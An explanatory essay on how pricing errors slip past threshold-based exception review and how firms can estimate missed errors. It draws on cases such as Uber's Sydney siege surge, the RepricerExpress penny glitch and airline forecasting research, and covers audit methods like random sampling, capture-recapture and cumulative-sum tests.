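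Weekly updates still leave some labels wrong. Suppose headquarters changes 300 of a store's register prices a week, spread evenly over the days. If staff replace the labels every Monday, each outdated label stays up for half a week on average, so about 150 of the store's 10,000 products have a wrong label at any moment. The store could avoid this by delaying price increases at the register until staff had replaced the labels.

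### Wrong in context: Uber during the Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's business district, and people hurried to leave the area. Uber's software raises fares automatically when more people want rides than there are cars, a practice called *surge pricing*. CNNMoney (2014) reported that day that fares had quadrupled, and IBTimes UK's *Uber apologises for surge pricing during Sydney siege* gives a minimum fare of 100 Australian dollars.

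The software was working as Uber had designed it. Demand had risen sharply, and a higher fare could bring in more drivers. If fares also reach four times the normal level on New Year's Eve, a threshold above that level would not flag the siege fares, and one below it would flag fares all over the city on every busy night. The fare and the number of waiting passengers might be identical on both occasions. The software would need information from outside the pricing system, such as a police warning or a news alert, to tell them apart.

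Even then, a flag might not have been enough. During the siege, an Uber spokesperson told CNNMoney that surge pricing was in place only to encourage more drivers to pick up passengers from the area, so someone at the company already knew about the fares and was defending them. A reviewer with the same view would have approved the price. The second premise, that the reviewer can tell a right price from a wrong one, would then have failed.

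Uber changed course the same day. It offered free rides out of the district and refunded the higher fares passengers had already paid. Eight days later, Curran (2014) wrote in Uber's public statement, *An Apology*, that not stopping surge pricing immediately "was the wrong decision" and that the company was working on a global policy for such events. The statement describes no alert or limit in place during the siege.

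Fares surged again after a bomb exploded in New York in September 2016, and Uber again appeared to be refunding passengers, according to Fortune (2016). Some people defended the increase, arguing that drivers are unlikely to head towards an attack without extra pay. That argument supports paying drivers more, which a company can do without charging passengers more. If the company decides whether to do this before an emergency, a reviewer will not have to decide in a few minutes.

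### Too fast or too many: RepricerExpress and 6pm.com

RepricerExpress is a tool from Northern Ireland that adjusts sellers' prices on Amazon. On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 in the evening, it cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site, many of them to a penny.

Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* reports that RepricerExpress was never supposed to go below the minimum price each seller had set, but somehow ignored this safeguard. The minimum was part of the same software that produced the wrong prices, so one fault could both produce a wrong price and disable the minimum. A limit in a separate system, such as the minimum prices that sellers can now store on Amazon, would not have depended on RepricerExpress.

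Reviewing the prices one by one would have been too slow. Suppose a seller had 3,000 affected products and started the moment the fault began. At 30 seconds per price, one person could correct 120 of them within the hour, or 4 percent, and the faulty software might have changed those back. Any of the usual thresholds would flag a price of one penny, but the seller needs a way to stop all the sales at once.

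Reports of the losses vary widely:

- Smith (2014), in *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell*, reported that some sellers were up to 30,000 dollars out of pocket.
- The owner of a video games retailer told Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) that the company had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78.
- In EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, a merchant claimed to have lost stock worth 100,000 pounds within two hours.

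Some of this variation probably comes from counting orders at different stages. Amazon told Business Insider that it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders immediately and that sellers would pay no fees on them, so an estimate from Friday evening could include many goods that never left the warehouse. Some sellers' accounts differ from Amazon's, however, and one seller complained that Amazon had neglected a request for help that Friday.

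Someone at 6pm.com, a discount site owned by the shoe retailer Zappos, entered the company's pricing rules incorrectly, and every product that normally cost more than $49.95 dropped to that price, according to Digital Commerce 360. The mistake in effect capped prices across the whole site, which shows that a hard limit can cause a mass pricing error as well as prevent one.

The Register's *Zappos.com's little sister loses $1.6m in pricing cockup* (2010) reports that the wrong prices went live at midnight and stayed until around 6 in the morning. A test with a 30 percent threshold would have flagged only products that had cost more than about 71 dollars, since a 70-dollar pair of shoes fell by less than 29 percent. A clearance site may need a much looser threshold, and at 50 percent the test would have missed everything that had cost less than about 100 dollars.

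The expensive products would still have produced many flags, but only an employee awake at midnight could have acted on them. The company lost about 1.6 million dollars in six hours, or roughly 270,000 an hour. If sales were steady, someone on call who switched off the rule after 15 minutes would have limited the loss to about 67,000. The same Digital Commerce 360 article mentions a much longer error, a 48-hour fault at Amazon in 2010 that cut the prices of Marvel graphic novels from as much as 125 dollars to 15.

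### When the seller has to honour the price

The loss from a wrong price also depends on whether the seller can cancel the orders. Zappos could have, because its terms allowed it to refuse orders that resulted from pricing mistakes. *Zappos takes the high road once again, bites a $1.6 million bullet* (Bickers, 2010) reports that the company fulfilled them all because it felt this was right for its customers. Techdirt's *Zappos Admits Pricing Mistake Cost It $1.6 Million* (2010) describes a familiar sequence in which other shops cancel the orders, attract bad publicity and then honour the wrong price.

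Cancelling can still be the cheaper choice for a very large error. In 2013 a big online shop listed $1,000 treadmills for $33 and cancelled the orders, according to an article by an analytics company in Digital Commerce 360. The article says the incident was expensive and damaged customer satisfaction, but gives no figures.

Cancelling a sale is much harder once customers have the goods. In November 2025 the Italian electronics chain Mediaworld offered holders of its loyalty card an iPad Air for 15 euros instead of 879, according to heise online's *Italy*. Customers ordered online, paid, and collected the iPads in shops. Mediaworld said the price had been visible only very briefly, but it did not write to the buyers until 11 days after the sale.

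The company told them they could return the iPad for a refund and a 20-euro voucher, or keep it and pay the normal price less 150 euros. Compared with an ordinary sale, Mediaworld loses 150 euros on a buyer who pays and 864 euros on one who successfully refuses both options. A returned iPad costs it the voucher and any value the device has lost.

Italian law can invalidate a contract if it contains an error that is fundamental and recognisable. A consumer lawyer told the Italian edition of *Wired* that a price cut of almost 98 percent does not by itself prove such an error, because shoppers are used to constant promotions.

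Rules on cancelling mispriced sales differ between countries and industries. In Turkey, the trade ministry's advertising board fined a company 1,083,706 lira for cancelling online orders on the grounds of a "price error", as TRT Haber's *'Fiyat hatası' gerekçesiyle iptal edilen siparişe 1 milyon TL ceza* reported in November 2026. In the United States, airlines may not raise the price of a ticket after selling it, but the Department of Transportation took no action when United voided its mispriced tickets. In May 2015 the department announced that it would not enforce the ban for mistaken fares if the airline proved the mistake and reimbursed passengers for reasonable expenses incurred because of the booking.

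A duty to honour the price makes a late review less valuable. For each order that customers have already placed when the firm corrects the price, the expected cost is

*u* × *g* + (1 − *u*) × *v*

where *u* is the chance that the firm has to honour the order, by law or because of bad publicity, *g* is the gap between the right price and the wrong one, and *v* is the cost of cancelling.

Suppose the shop's 500 toasters sell evenly over ten hours at 4 dollars instead of 40. Without a review, the shop ships all 500 and loses 36 dollars on each, or 18,000 dollars in total. If a reviewer corrects the price after five hours, before any have shipped, the shop cancels the orders placed so far and gives each affected customer a 5-dollar voucher.

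| Chance of having to honour the orders | Loss on the 250 orders already placed | Loss the review prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,250 | $16,750 |
| 50% | $5,125 | $12,875 |
| 100% | $9,000 | $9,000 |

Blocking the price before it goes live prevents the full 18,000-dollar loss in every row. It therefore saves 1,250 dollars more than a review five hours later if the shop can cancel orders freely, and 9,000 dollars more if it can't. A firm with a strict duty to honour its prices has more reason to accept the false alarms that come with blocking.

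Fast delivery can hold a seller to a wrong price much as a legal duty does. RepricerExpress users who packed their own parcels could cancel the orders, and Amazon promised not to penalise them. Those whose goods had already shipped had to let customers keep what they had bought for a penny.

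## Errors spread across many ordinary-looking prices

Most of the wrong prices described so far were easy to recognise once somebody looked at them. But an error can also be spread across thousands of prices that are all slightly too low, or across prices that are each reasonable but together treat some customers worse than others. A reviewer who checked any one of these prices would find nothing to correct.

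Suppose a shop sells 10,000 products like the toaster, each with a usual price of 40 dollars that varies for good reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 dollars. The shop flags any price more than 3 standard deviations from its average. On a normal day, about 27 products are flagged by chance. Then a fault takes 1 dollar, or half a standard deviation, off every price. The number of flags rises to only about 64, and the other 9,936 or so wrong prices pass. If the shop sells five of each product a day, it loses 50,000 dollars a day, and the flagged products account for about 320 dollars of that. In the model *f* × *r* × *t* × *c*, *f* is about 0.6 percent, so even perfect reviewers could prevent only about 0.6 percent of the loss.

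The fault also gets harder to detect. If the shop calculates its averages over the past month, then after a month they will also be 1 dollar lower, and the number of flags will go back to 27. A test on the average of all 10,000 prices would have found the fault on the first day, but an exception check compares prices one at a time.

### An airline whose forecasts were always too high

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) reports biases of this kind at a large US airline, which shared its data on condition of anonymity. The figures here come from a January 2023 working-paper version, which covers nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years. The researchers had the airline's bookings, website searches, forecasts, and pricing software code.

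No single department at the airline sets the price a customer sees. Network planning decides where to fly and with how many seats, pricing draws up the list of fares, and revenue management forecasts demand. The software combines these inputs using a method based on EMSRb, the rule from the railway simulations.

The researchers found several problems that affected flights across the network:

- The software prices each flight separately. If the 8 o'clock flight is filling up, some of its customers will switch to the 10 o'clock flight, but the software does not allow for this and leaves the later flight's price alone. It doesn't use competitors' prices either.
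- The pricing department lists fares that are too low according to the revenue management department's own estimates of demand. In 98 percent of the sample, those estimates implied that the airline would earn more by charging more than the lowest fare on the list.
- The revenue management department's forecasts are too high. On average they exceeded actual demand by 15 percent. The gap was nearly 25 percent early in the booking period and 8 percent close to departure.
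- In almost 12 percent of cases, the software set aside seats for fares that no longer existed, because the two departments used separate computer systems.

The analysts deliberately set the forecasts high because they knew that the software tended to price seats too cheaply, and a higher forecast raises the price. Every analyst in the department did this, usually by scaling up the forecast demand for several routes at once.

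A check on individual flights would have trouble detecting this bias. If a flight has 20 bookings still to come, a 15 percent bias is three passengers, and chance alone often moves the total by four or five. The analysts tended to quickly lower forecasts that were more than 50 percent too high, probably because the airline judged the department partly on forecast accuracy, but the general bias remained.

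### Why correcting one department changes little

Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated correcting each department's mistakes on 39 routes where no other airline flew nonstop. They used their own estimates of what customers would pay.

When the pricing department dropped every fare that looked too low according to the forecasts, the airline sold about 24 percent fewer seats and its revenue fell by 5 percent. The forecasts were inflated, so fares that looked too low were often about right. Reducing the forecast inflation while keeping the old list of fares also lowered revenue. Increasing the forecast inflation by more than half would have raised revenue by less than 1 percent.

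An earlier version of the paper, from October 2022, also tested a better demand model. Hortaçsu and colleagues gave the software their own estimates, which differed by route and allowed for substitution between flights, and left everything else unchanged. Revenue rose by less than 2 percent. The planes usually had enough empty seats for the software to keep offering the same low fares.

The January 2023 version also simulated a single decision-maker who uses accurate forecasts to set all prices together. The table compares this with the pricing department's correction. A traveller's benefit is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, and the total is the sum of travellers' benefits and the airline's revenue.

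| Change from current practice | Revenue | Benefit to leisure travellers | Benefit to business travellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pricing department drops fares that look too low | −5% | −40% | −1% | −5% |
| One decision-maker sets all prices | +14% | +8% | −23% | −6% |

The single decision-maker charges less early in the booking period, which helps leisure travellers, and more just before departure, when business travellers book. The airline gains, but business travellers lose so much that the combined welfare of travellers and the airline falls. The published version also concludes that fully coordinated prices would lower welfare. Correcting a pricing error that costs the airline money can therefore hurt its customers more than it helps the airline.

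Hiring better reviewers would not be enough for the airline to collect the extra 14 percent. The researchers could calculate the coordinated prices only for routes with at most two flights a day, because the number of combinations grows too fast as flights are added. The 14 percent is also an estimate from a model of demand, for routes without nonstop competition.

The errors offset one another, as they did in the railway simulations, so an analyst reviewing exceptions may reduce the airline's revenue by making one flight's forecast more accurate.

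### Forecasts that make themselves come true

The US airline's forecasts stayed above its bookings, so anyone who compared the two over many flights could find the bias. But a wrong forecast can also change the bookings until they match it. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how this happens. Many people would pay the higher price but buy the cheap ticket when they can, while an airline assumes that cheap and expensive tickets attract separate groups of customers.

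Take a flight with 100 seats and two fares, 150 and 300 dollars. Because the cheap fare is half the expensive one, the rule from the two-class train tells the software to hold back as many seats as it expects to sell at 300 dollars. Suppose 100 people want to fly:

- 20 will pay no more than 150 dollars.
- 60 are flexible. They would pay 300 dollars, but take a 150-dollar ticket if one is on sale.
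- 20 always buy the 300-dollar ticket, because they need to be able to change it, and they book last.

The initial forecast is 60 expensive tickets, so the airline puts 40 cheap ones on sale. If the first two groups book in mixed order, 30 of the cheap tickets go to flexible customers. The other 30 flexible customers find the cheap class closed and pay 300 dollars, as do the 20 customers who always pay that price, so the airline sells 50 expensive tickets.

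The software records this as demand for 50 and lowers its forecast by, say, a fifth of the difference, to 58. On the next flight it releases two more cheap tickets, more of the flexible customers get one, and sales at 300 dollars fall again.

| Flight | Forecast, and seats held back | Tickets sold at $300 | Gap | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 | 50 | 10 | $21,000 |
| 11th | 44 | 38 | 6 | $19,800 |
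| 19th | 36 | 32 | 4 | $19,200 |
| 32nd | 28 | 26 | 2 | $18,600 |
| 46th | 24 | 23 | 1 | $18,300 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 | $18,000 |

Suppose the airline flags a flight when expensive bookings differ from the forecast by more than 20. No flight in the table would be flagged, because the largest gap is 10, on the first flight, and the gap shrinks as revenue falls. By the end the forecast is exactly right, so even a test on the average gap would find nothing. Yet the airline would earn $24,000 per flight if it sold no cheap tickets, because 80 people would pay $300.

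A review could make this worse. An analyst who sees 38 bookings against a forecast of 44 would naturally lower the forecast, and the airline would then release cheap tickets even faster. Every customer appears in the records here, but many at the wrong fare, whereas booking limits keep some demand out of the records.

The example also suggests why the US airline's analysts may have been right to inflate their forecasts. If the airline in the example raised every forecast by 15 percent before using it, it would end up holding back about 42 seats instead of 20 and earn about 1,600 dollars more per flight. Its forecasts would then always be 15 percent too high, and a reviewer who removed the extra 15 percent would start the decline again.

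Two years before the article, the same three researchers presented a harsher case at a conference (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello 2004). In their example, the cheap fare is 70 percent of the expensive one. On average, 50 customers want only a cheap ticket, 50 take whichever is cheaper, and 50 always buy the expensive one. The best policy is to hold back 95 of the 100 seats for expensive tickets. An airline that never updated its wrong assumptions would hold back 70 and earn about 91 percent of what a plane full of expensive tickets brings in. In the simulation, an airline that started by holding back all 100 seats and kept learning from its sales ended up holding back almost none, and its revenue fell to about 70 percent of a plane full of expensive tickets. Its decisions got worse with more data because it was using the data to refine a wrong model.

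These are mathematical results and simulations, and they do not show how much money real airlines lose this way. Kleywegt and colleagues say only that some practitioners know of the effect. Its size depends on how many flexible customers can get the cheap fare, and conditions such as booking 14 days ahead exclude some of them. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that 91 percent of customers at the US airline bought the cheapest fare available. One would expect this if flexible customers were common, but it doesn't show how many of those buyers would have paid more.

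### Prices that differ between groups

The errors so far cost the firm money. A pattern of prices can also be unacceptable for other reasons while the firm loses nothing.

In 2015 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that The Princeton Review, a company that prepares students for university entrance tests, charged different prices for the same online tutoring depending on the customer's ZIP code. The price of its Premier course ranged from 6,600 to 8,400 dollars. *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service* covers the price of another of the company's packages in 32,989 ZIP codes. There were only three prices: 2,760 dollars in 74 percent of the ZIP codes, 3,000 in 18 percent and 3,240 in 8 percent.

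A 30 percent threshold would flag none of these differences. The highest price for the Premier course was 27 percent above the lowest, and the gap for the other package was 17 percent. A reviewer who looked up any one area would also have found the price the company meant to charge there.

The pattern appeared only when researchers combined the prices with census data, since the company's price records alone would not have shown who lived in each ZIP code. *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* calculated that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live in a ZIP code with one of the higher prices. Fortune (2015) reported the same finding as population shares: Asian Americans were 4.9 percent of the US population but more than 8 percent of the people in the most expensive areas.

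The Princeton Review told ProPublica that its regional prices depended on the "costs of running our business and the competitive attributes of the given market". The cost argument is weaker for online tutoring than for classes because, according to the study of the three prices, the same tutors serve customers everywhere. Competition could still differ between regions. ProPublica described the effect on Asians as unexpected and did not accuse the company of intending it. The analysis is based on where people live, not on what customers actually paid.

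The firm or the law has to set the standard for when a price difference between groups of customers is an error. A shop can define a toaster priced below cost as an error without knowing anything about its customers. To check for unequal treatment, it has to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept, and then obtain data on those groups.

Price tests can create similar differences between individual customers. Suppose an online grocer tests how shoppers respond to prices by charging some of them 5 percent more than usual and others 5 percent less. Every price is close to normal, so an item-by-item check passes them all.

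The effect on customers depends on how the grocer assigns the prices. If it draws a new price at random for each product, the differences mostly cancel out over a basket of 25 items. If it puts each customer in a high-price or low-price group for every product, a basket that normally costs 150 dollars costs one customer 157.50 dollars and another 142.50. Over a year of weekly shopping, the first customer pays 780 dollars more than the second for the same food. Somebody has to add up prices by customer to notice this.

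### Prices that rise together

A comparison with competitors can detect a price that is too high only if the competitors charge less. When several sellers' software raises prices together, the prices stay close to one another, and after a while they are also close to their own past averages. The sellers' checks then don't flag the increase, even though customers are paying more.

The laboratory game that Normann and colleagues ran is a simple example of how this can work. Two sellers each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one as long as the price was no higher than 4. The algorithm had learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms, without instructions to keep prices high:

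- If both sellers charged 4 in the last round, charge 4 again.
- If both charged 1, go back to 4.
- After any other combination, charge 1.

When both sellers charge 4, each earns 120 points a round. If one cuts its price to 3, it takes all the customers and earns 180, but the algorithm then charges 1 in the next round. If the first seller also charges 1, each earns only 30 in that round. Undercutting therefore earns 210 points over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4, so the threat of a price cut makes competing unprofitable.

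Suppose one of these sellers reviews any price change of more than 30 percent. The check never flags a price that stays at 4, although customers would pay much less if the sellers competed. It does flag the algorithm's drop from 4 to 1. If a reviewer takes this drop for a mistake and restores the price to 4, the algorithm can't return to its normal level, because it goes back to 4 only after both sellers have charged 1. Customers then keep buying from the other seller at 1.

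People in the experiment often did this without any flags. When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, those who could override it chose a higher price in 32 to 43 percent of cases, depending on the game. Its recommendations of 1 lasted almost two rounds on average, when one would have been enough. Together with the undercutting described earlier, this held prices down.

The table shows the average price that customers paid in the first and last of the five games.

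| What sellers could do | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Set prices themselves | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Hand pricing to the algorithm for a whole game | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Adopt the algorithm and override it in any round | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Sellers without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high. Sellers who could hand their pricing to an algorithm started with higher prices, but fewer of them handed it over in later games. After the first game, both sellers used the algorithm, which kept the price at 4, in only about a quarter of markets. In about a third of the markets where only one seller used it, the other exploited it by undercutting it, waiting for it to charge 1, matching that price so that it returned to 4, and then undercutting it again. The seller using the algorithm earned about 21 points a round in these markets, compared with 90 in the other markets where only one seller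 used it.

Normann and colleagues conclude that regulators should be cautious about assuming that pricing algorithms raise prices, because people may not adopt them or follow them. Their conclusion is less reassuring for firms that review by exception. Sellers in the override group could see and change every price before it took effect, like a manager who approves each price. Under exception review, nobody looks at a price that stays at 4, which is closer to handing over control completely. Competing firms may also use different algorithms, while both sellers in this experiment had the same one.

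Some evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), cited by Normann and colleagues, which compared places with only two competing stations. Profit margins were significantly higher where both stations used pricing algorithms. Where only one did, margins were about the same as under human pricing. A station that checked its prices against its rival's would have seen no cause for concern in the smallest differences, whether the prices matched because of competition or because both had risen.

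## How firms can find what the thresholds missed

Reviewers check only the prices that the thresholds flag, so a firm can't tell from their verdicts how many errors the thresholds miss. To estimate that number, the firm needs evidence that doesn't depend on the thresholds.

### Checking unflagged prices at random

Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 unflagged prices. Its staff check 3,000 of them at random and find no errors. If a share *p* of the million is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is

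(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

At a *p* of 0.1 percent, this is about 5 percent. The shop can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.1 percent, so there could still be up to 1,000 wrong prices. For a sample of *n* prices with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so halving it takes twice as many checks.

A sample can easily miss very rare errors. If 100 of the million prices are wrong, a sample of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them. Checking 3,000 prices takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each, or 1,000 hours at the 20 minutes that Amazon's auditors need for each product. The shop could instead check 100 prices a day for a month, but the result would be an average for the month, and the shop could miss one very bad day.

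Lawyers already audit this way when software searches a company's documents for a lawsuit. They draw a random sample from the documents the software set aside and count the relevant ones. According to a court ruling on FindLaw, the company Deal Genius found 2 relevant documents in such a sample of 2,397. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, gives a similar example with 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. In that example, all the documents set aside could include anywhere from 60 to 810 relevant ones, and the search's recall, the share of all relevant documents it found, could be anywhere from 83 to 99 percent. These ranges are wide because the estimate rests on only three relevant documents.

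ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unflagged cases can also make recall look too high. The firm should therefore recheck some of the reviewed cases too. Suppose a shop's reviewers confirm 80 errors, and a random audit suggests that another 20 went unflagged. Recall appears to be 80 percent. But if 10 of the 80 were correct prices, and the reviewers dismissed 15 flagged prices that were wrong, they found 70 of 105 errors, or 67 percent.

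Auditors also need information that the pricing software did not use. An auditor who checks the 4-dollar toaster's price against the same mistyped cost would also approve it. Checking the supplier's invoice would reveal the mistake but take longer.

### Giving large sellers a greater chance

A simple random sample gives a product that sells once a year the same chance of being picked as one that sells every minute. Financial auditors often make an item's chance proportional to the amount of money it involves instead. Suppose the 10,000 best sellers among the shop's million products bring in half of its sales. A simple sample of 3,000 products would include about 30 of the best sellers, while a sample weighted by sales would include about 1,500.

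To draw the weighted sample, the software goes through the products, keeping a running total of their daily sales, and picks the product at every 3,333rd dollar. A product with sales of 333 dollars a day has a 10 percent chance of selection, and one with sales above 3,333 dollars is certain to be selected. If all 3,000 prices are right, the shop can be 95 percent confident that products with wrong prices account for no more than about 0.1 percent of its sales, or 10,000 dollars a day. This limit is more useful than one on the number of wrong prices, because most wrong prices might be on products that hardly sell.

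Weighting a sample by sales can miss pricing errors because a wrong price changes the sales. If a shop lists a toaster at 400 dollars by mistake and nobody buys it, the sample can't include it. The shop can avoid this by weighting each product by its sales in an earlier period and taking a separate sample of new products and those that have stopped selling.

### Comparing two sources of errors

A firm can estimate its total number of pricing errors by looking for them in two independent ways and counting how many errors both find. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

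Suppose a shop's flags find 80 wrong prices in a month and customers complain about 50, and 20 are in both groups. Of the 50 errors that customers found, the flags caught 20, or 40 percent. If the flags catch 40 percent of all errors, the 80 they found are 40 percent of the total:

80 × 50 / 20 = 200

The two sources together found 110 different errors (80 + 50 − 20), so about 90 remain undetected. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same calculation for two factory inspectors who examine the same goods.

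The estimate is imprecise because it depends on the 20 errors in the overlap. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sets of records to estimate how many cases each one missed, uses a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. With the shop's figures, that version gives a total of 196 errors and a 95 percent range of about 141 to 250, so the number of unseen errors could be as low as 31 or as high as 140.

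A larger problem arises when both sources tend to find the same kind of error. Customers and thresholds are both more likely to catch a toaster priced at 400 dollars than one priced at 44. In the following example, the totals are the same as before, but there are actually 440 errors.

| Errors | Actual number | Found by flags | Found by customers | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
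| Small | 400 | 48 | 30 | About 4 |
| Total | 440 | 80 | 50 | About 20 |

The formula still gives about 200. The flags catch 80 percent of the large errors and 12 percent of the small ones, but they seem to catch 40 percent of all errors because most of the overlap consists of large ones. The shop would believe it had 90 unseen errors when it had 330. Estimating large and small errors separately would give the right totals here, but the figure for small errors would depend on an overlap of only four.

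Epidemiologists have the same difficulty because doctors are more likely to report severe cases. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that this makes the estimated total too small. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a formula that gives a lower bound for whooping cough cases, because its researchers expected the records to miss milder ones. A shop should likewise treat its figure of 200 as a minimum. It can also add sources. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three, because two sources can't show whether they depend on each other. A random audit is a good third source for a shop, since it doesn't favour large errors.

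The estimate can also be too high. If reviewers correct half of the flagged errors before any customer sees them, nobody complains about those. In the first example, the overlap falls from 20 to 10 and the number of complaints from 50 to 40, so the estimate rises to 80 × 40 / 10, or 320, although the true total is still 200. Customers also rarely complain that something is too cheap, so the shop needs another way to find prices that are too low, such as checking products whose sales have suddenly jumped.

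Two pieces of software that use different formulas are still not independent if they rely on the same data. Walmart's two detectors both used the company's records of costs and competitors' prices, so a wrong figure in those records could cause errors in both.

### Testing averages

Random audits and second sources work for errors that somebody can recognise in a single price. A small error repeated across thousands of prices is easier to see in their average.

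Suppose a shop's prices normally differ from their expected values by about 10 percent, for good reasons, and a fault makes all of them 2 percent too low. For one price, that is a fifth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. The average of 10,000 prices varies much less. If the prices vary independently, its *standard error*, the amount by which it typically varies by chance, is

10% / √10,000 = 0.1%

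The 2 percent fault is 20 times that, so a test on the average would find it immediately.

Prices are seldom independent, however. A change in fuel costs or exchange rates moves many at once, and these movements don't cancel out in an average. If any two prices have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the average of *n* prices is

10% × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

| Correlation between prices | Standard error with 10,000 prices | Size of the 2% fault |
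|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20 standard errors |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 6 standard errors |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 2 standard errors |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.9 standard errors |

With a correlation of only 0.01, the fault is hard to tell from an ordinary market movement, and adding more products hardly helps. Comparing the affected prices with prices set by a different version of the software, under the same costs and exchange rates, helps more because it removes the shared movement.

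An overall average can also hide a fault in one group. If the prices of 100 products from one supplier are 2 percent too low, the average of all 10,000 falls by only 0.02 percent. The shop therefore also has to test averages by supplier, currency and software version, but testing more averages creates more false alarms. With 500 independent groups and a threshold of 2 standard errors, about 23 would cross it by chance. At 3 standard errors only one or two would, but the test would miss more real faults.

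A firm can also build a check on the overall pattern into the pricing software. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes a system that a major airline used to price seat upgrades. The system's designers set a minimum and a maximum share of bookings that could be priced lower than in the past, and could limit increases in the same way. If the maximum for cuts were 60 percent, for example, the software could not cut prices for 90 percent of bookings, even if each cut was small. The limit doesn't restrict the size of each cut, so it would allow very deep cuts for 50 percent of bookings. Because it compares new prices with past ones, it also can't show that the past prices were too low.

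### Adding up small changes

Slow errors need a test with a memory. Suppose a shop's average profit margin varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a fault lowers it by 1 point. A test that flags only days more than 3 standard deviations below normal would take 44 days on average to react. A *cumulative sum* adds up the shortfalls instead:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *d* − 0.5)

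Here *d* is the number of standard deviations by which today's margin is below normal. On ordinary days, subtracting 0.5 pulls *S* back towards zero. After the fault, *S* rises by about 0.5 a day. If the threshold is 5, the shop gets a flag after about ten days and, if the days are independent, a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

The normal margin used for comparison has to stay fixed, or a lasting error gradually becomes part of it. Long promotions cause false alarms because they lower the margin for many days in a row for good reasons.

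A cumulative test would have flagged the airline whose forecast of expensive tickets fell from 60 to 20 as bookings fell. No single forecast was off by more than 10 tickets, but each error lowered the next forecast by only a fifth of its size, so the errors over all the flights add up to about 200 tickets. The flag would show only that forecasts had been too high, not that the cheap tickets were the cause.

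### Comparing two ways of setting prices

To find the best fare, an airline has to try another pricing method and compare the revenue. It can't identify that fare by inspecting a sample of its prices, however it chooses the sample.

In the Iberia test, four systems took turns controlling the same flights, and which one came first depended on how the researchers compared them. On revenue per seat, the simplest measure Talluri and colleagues report, the existing system with analysts came first, at 60.70 euros. The researchers' prototype led only after they compared each system's growth with that of other flights on the same routes.

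Iberia's analysts chose the ten routes, and the researchers suspect they favoured routes that were doing poorly. The main organisational difficulty was keeping the analysts from interfering with the flights while the prototype was in control. The systems changed over on Mondays so that fewer round trips would involve two systems. The researchers left out Easter because it falls in a different week each year.

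Even so, the prototype's lead may have another explanation. Revenue on its own flights grew slightly less than under the existing system, and it came out ahead because revenue on the comparison flights grew much less in the weeks when the prototype was in use. Those weeks may have been weaker. But the prototype may also have drawn passengers from Iberia's other flights on the same routes, which would improve its own result and worsen the comparison result. Talluri and colleagues call this cannibalisation and give equations to test for it, but they left the full analysis to a companion paper.

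Retailers have an easier task because they can split thousands of products at random. Birr and colleagues ran 23 tests in 12 countries to compare Zalando's new software for sales events with its earlier, partly manual discounts. The tests covered 6.2 million articles and lasted from 4 to 10 days. The new software raised profit by about 6 percent, with a 95 percent range of 0.8 to 11 percent, and had no clear effect on sales. Zalando had required only that the software do no worse than the old process, because it also saved work.

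Short tests can favour deep discounts. *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* (2026), also from Zalando, explains that stock sold early in the season might have sold later at a higher margin, and that a week's results don't include that loss.

*Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) shows that when products compete, a test can even lead a firm to change prices in the wrong direction. Suppose two similar toasters cost a shop 25 dollars each and sell for 40. Each sells 100 a day, making a profit of 1,500 dollars. The shop cuts one to 36 dollars, and it now sells 160 and makes 1,760 dollars, while the other sells 60 and makes 900, so the cut looks very profitable. But if the shop cuts both prices and sells 120 of each, each toaster makes only 1,320 dollars, less than before the test. Using published estimates for Airbnb, Johari and colleagues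 found that such reversals may be common enough to concern firms. Grouping similar products, as Zalando does, reduces the problem.

Airlines have further constraints. In the 2023 upgrade pilot, the airline decided against showing different prices to similar customers because of legal and ethical concerns. It also rejected alternating between old and new prices from week to week, since people book long before they fly. Instead, it used the new prices in 12 markets and compared those markets with a weighted mix of 30 others, chosen to match the 12 as closely as possible over the nine weeks before the pilot. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* reports an average gain of 6.9 percent in upgrade revenue per booking over 17 weeks. Its figures for the two parts of the pilot, 0.5 percent for six weeks and 8.9 percent for eleven, imply an average closer to 5.9 percent.

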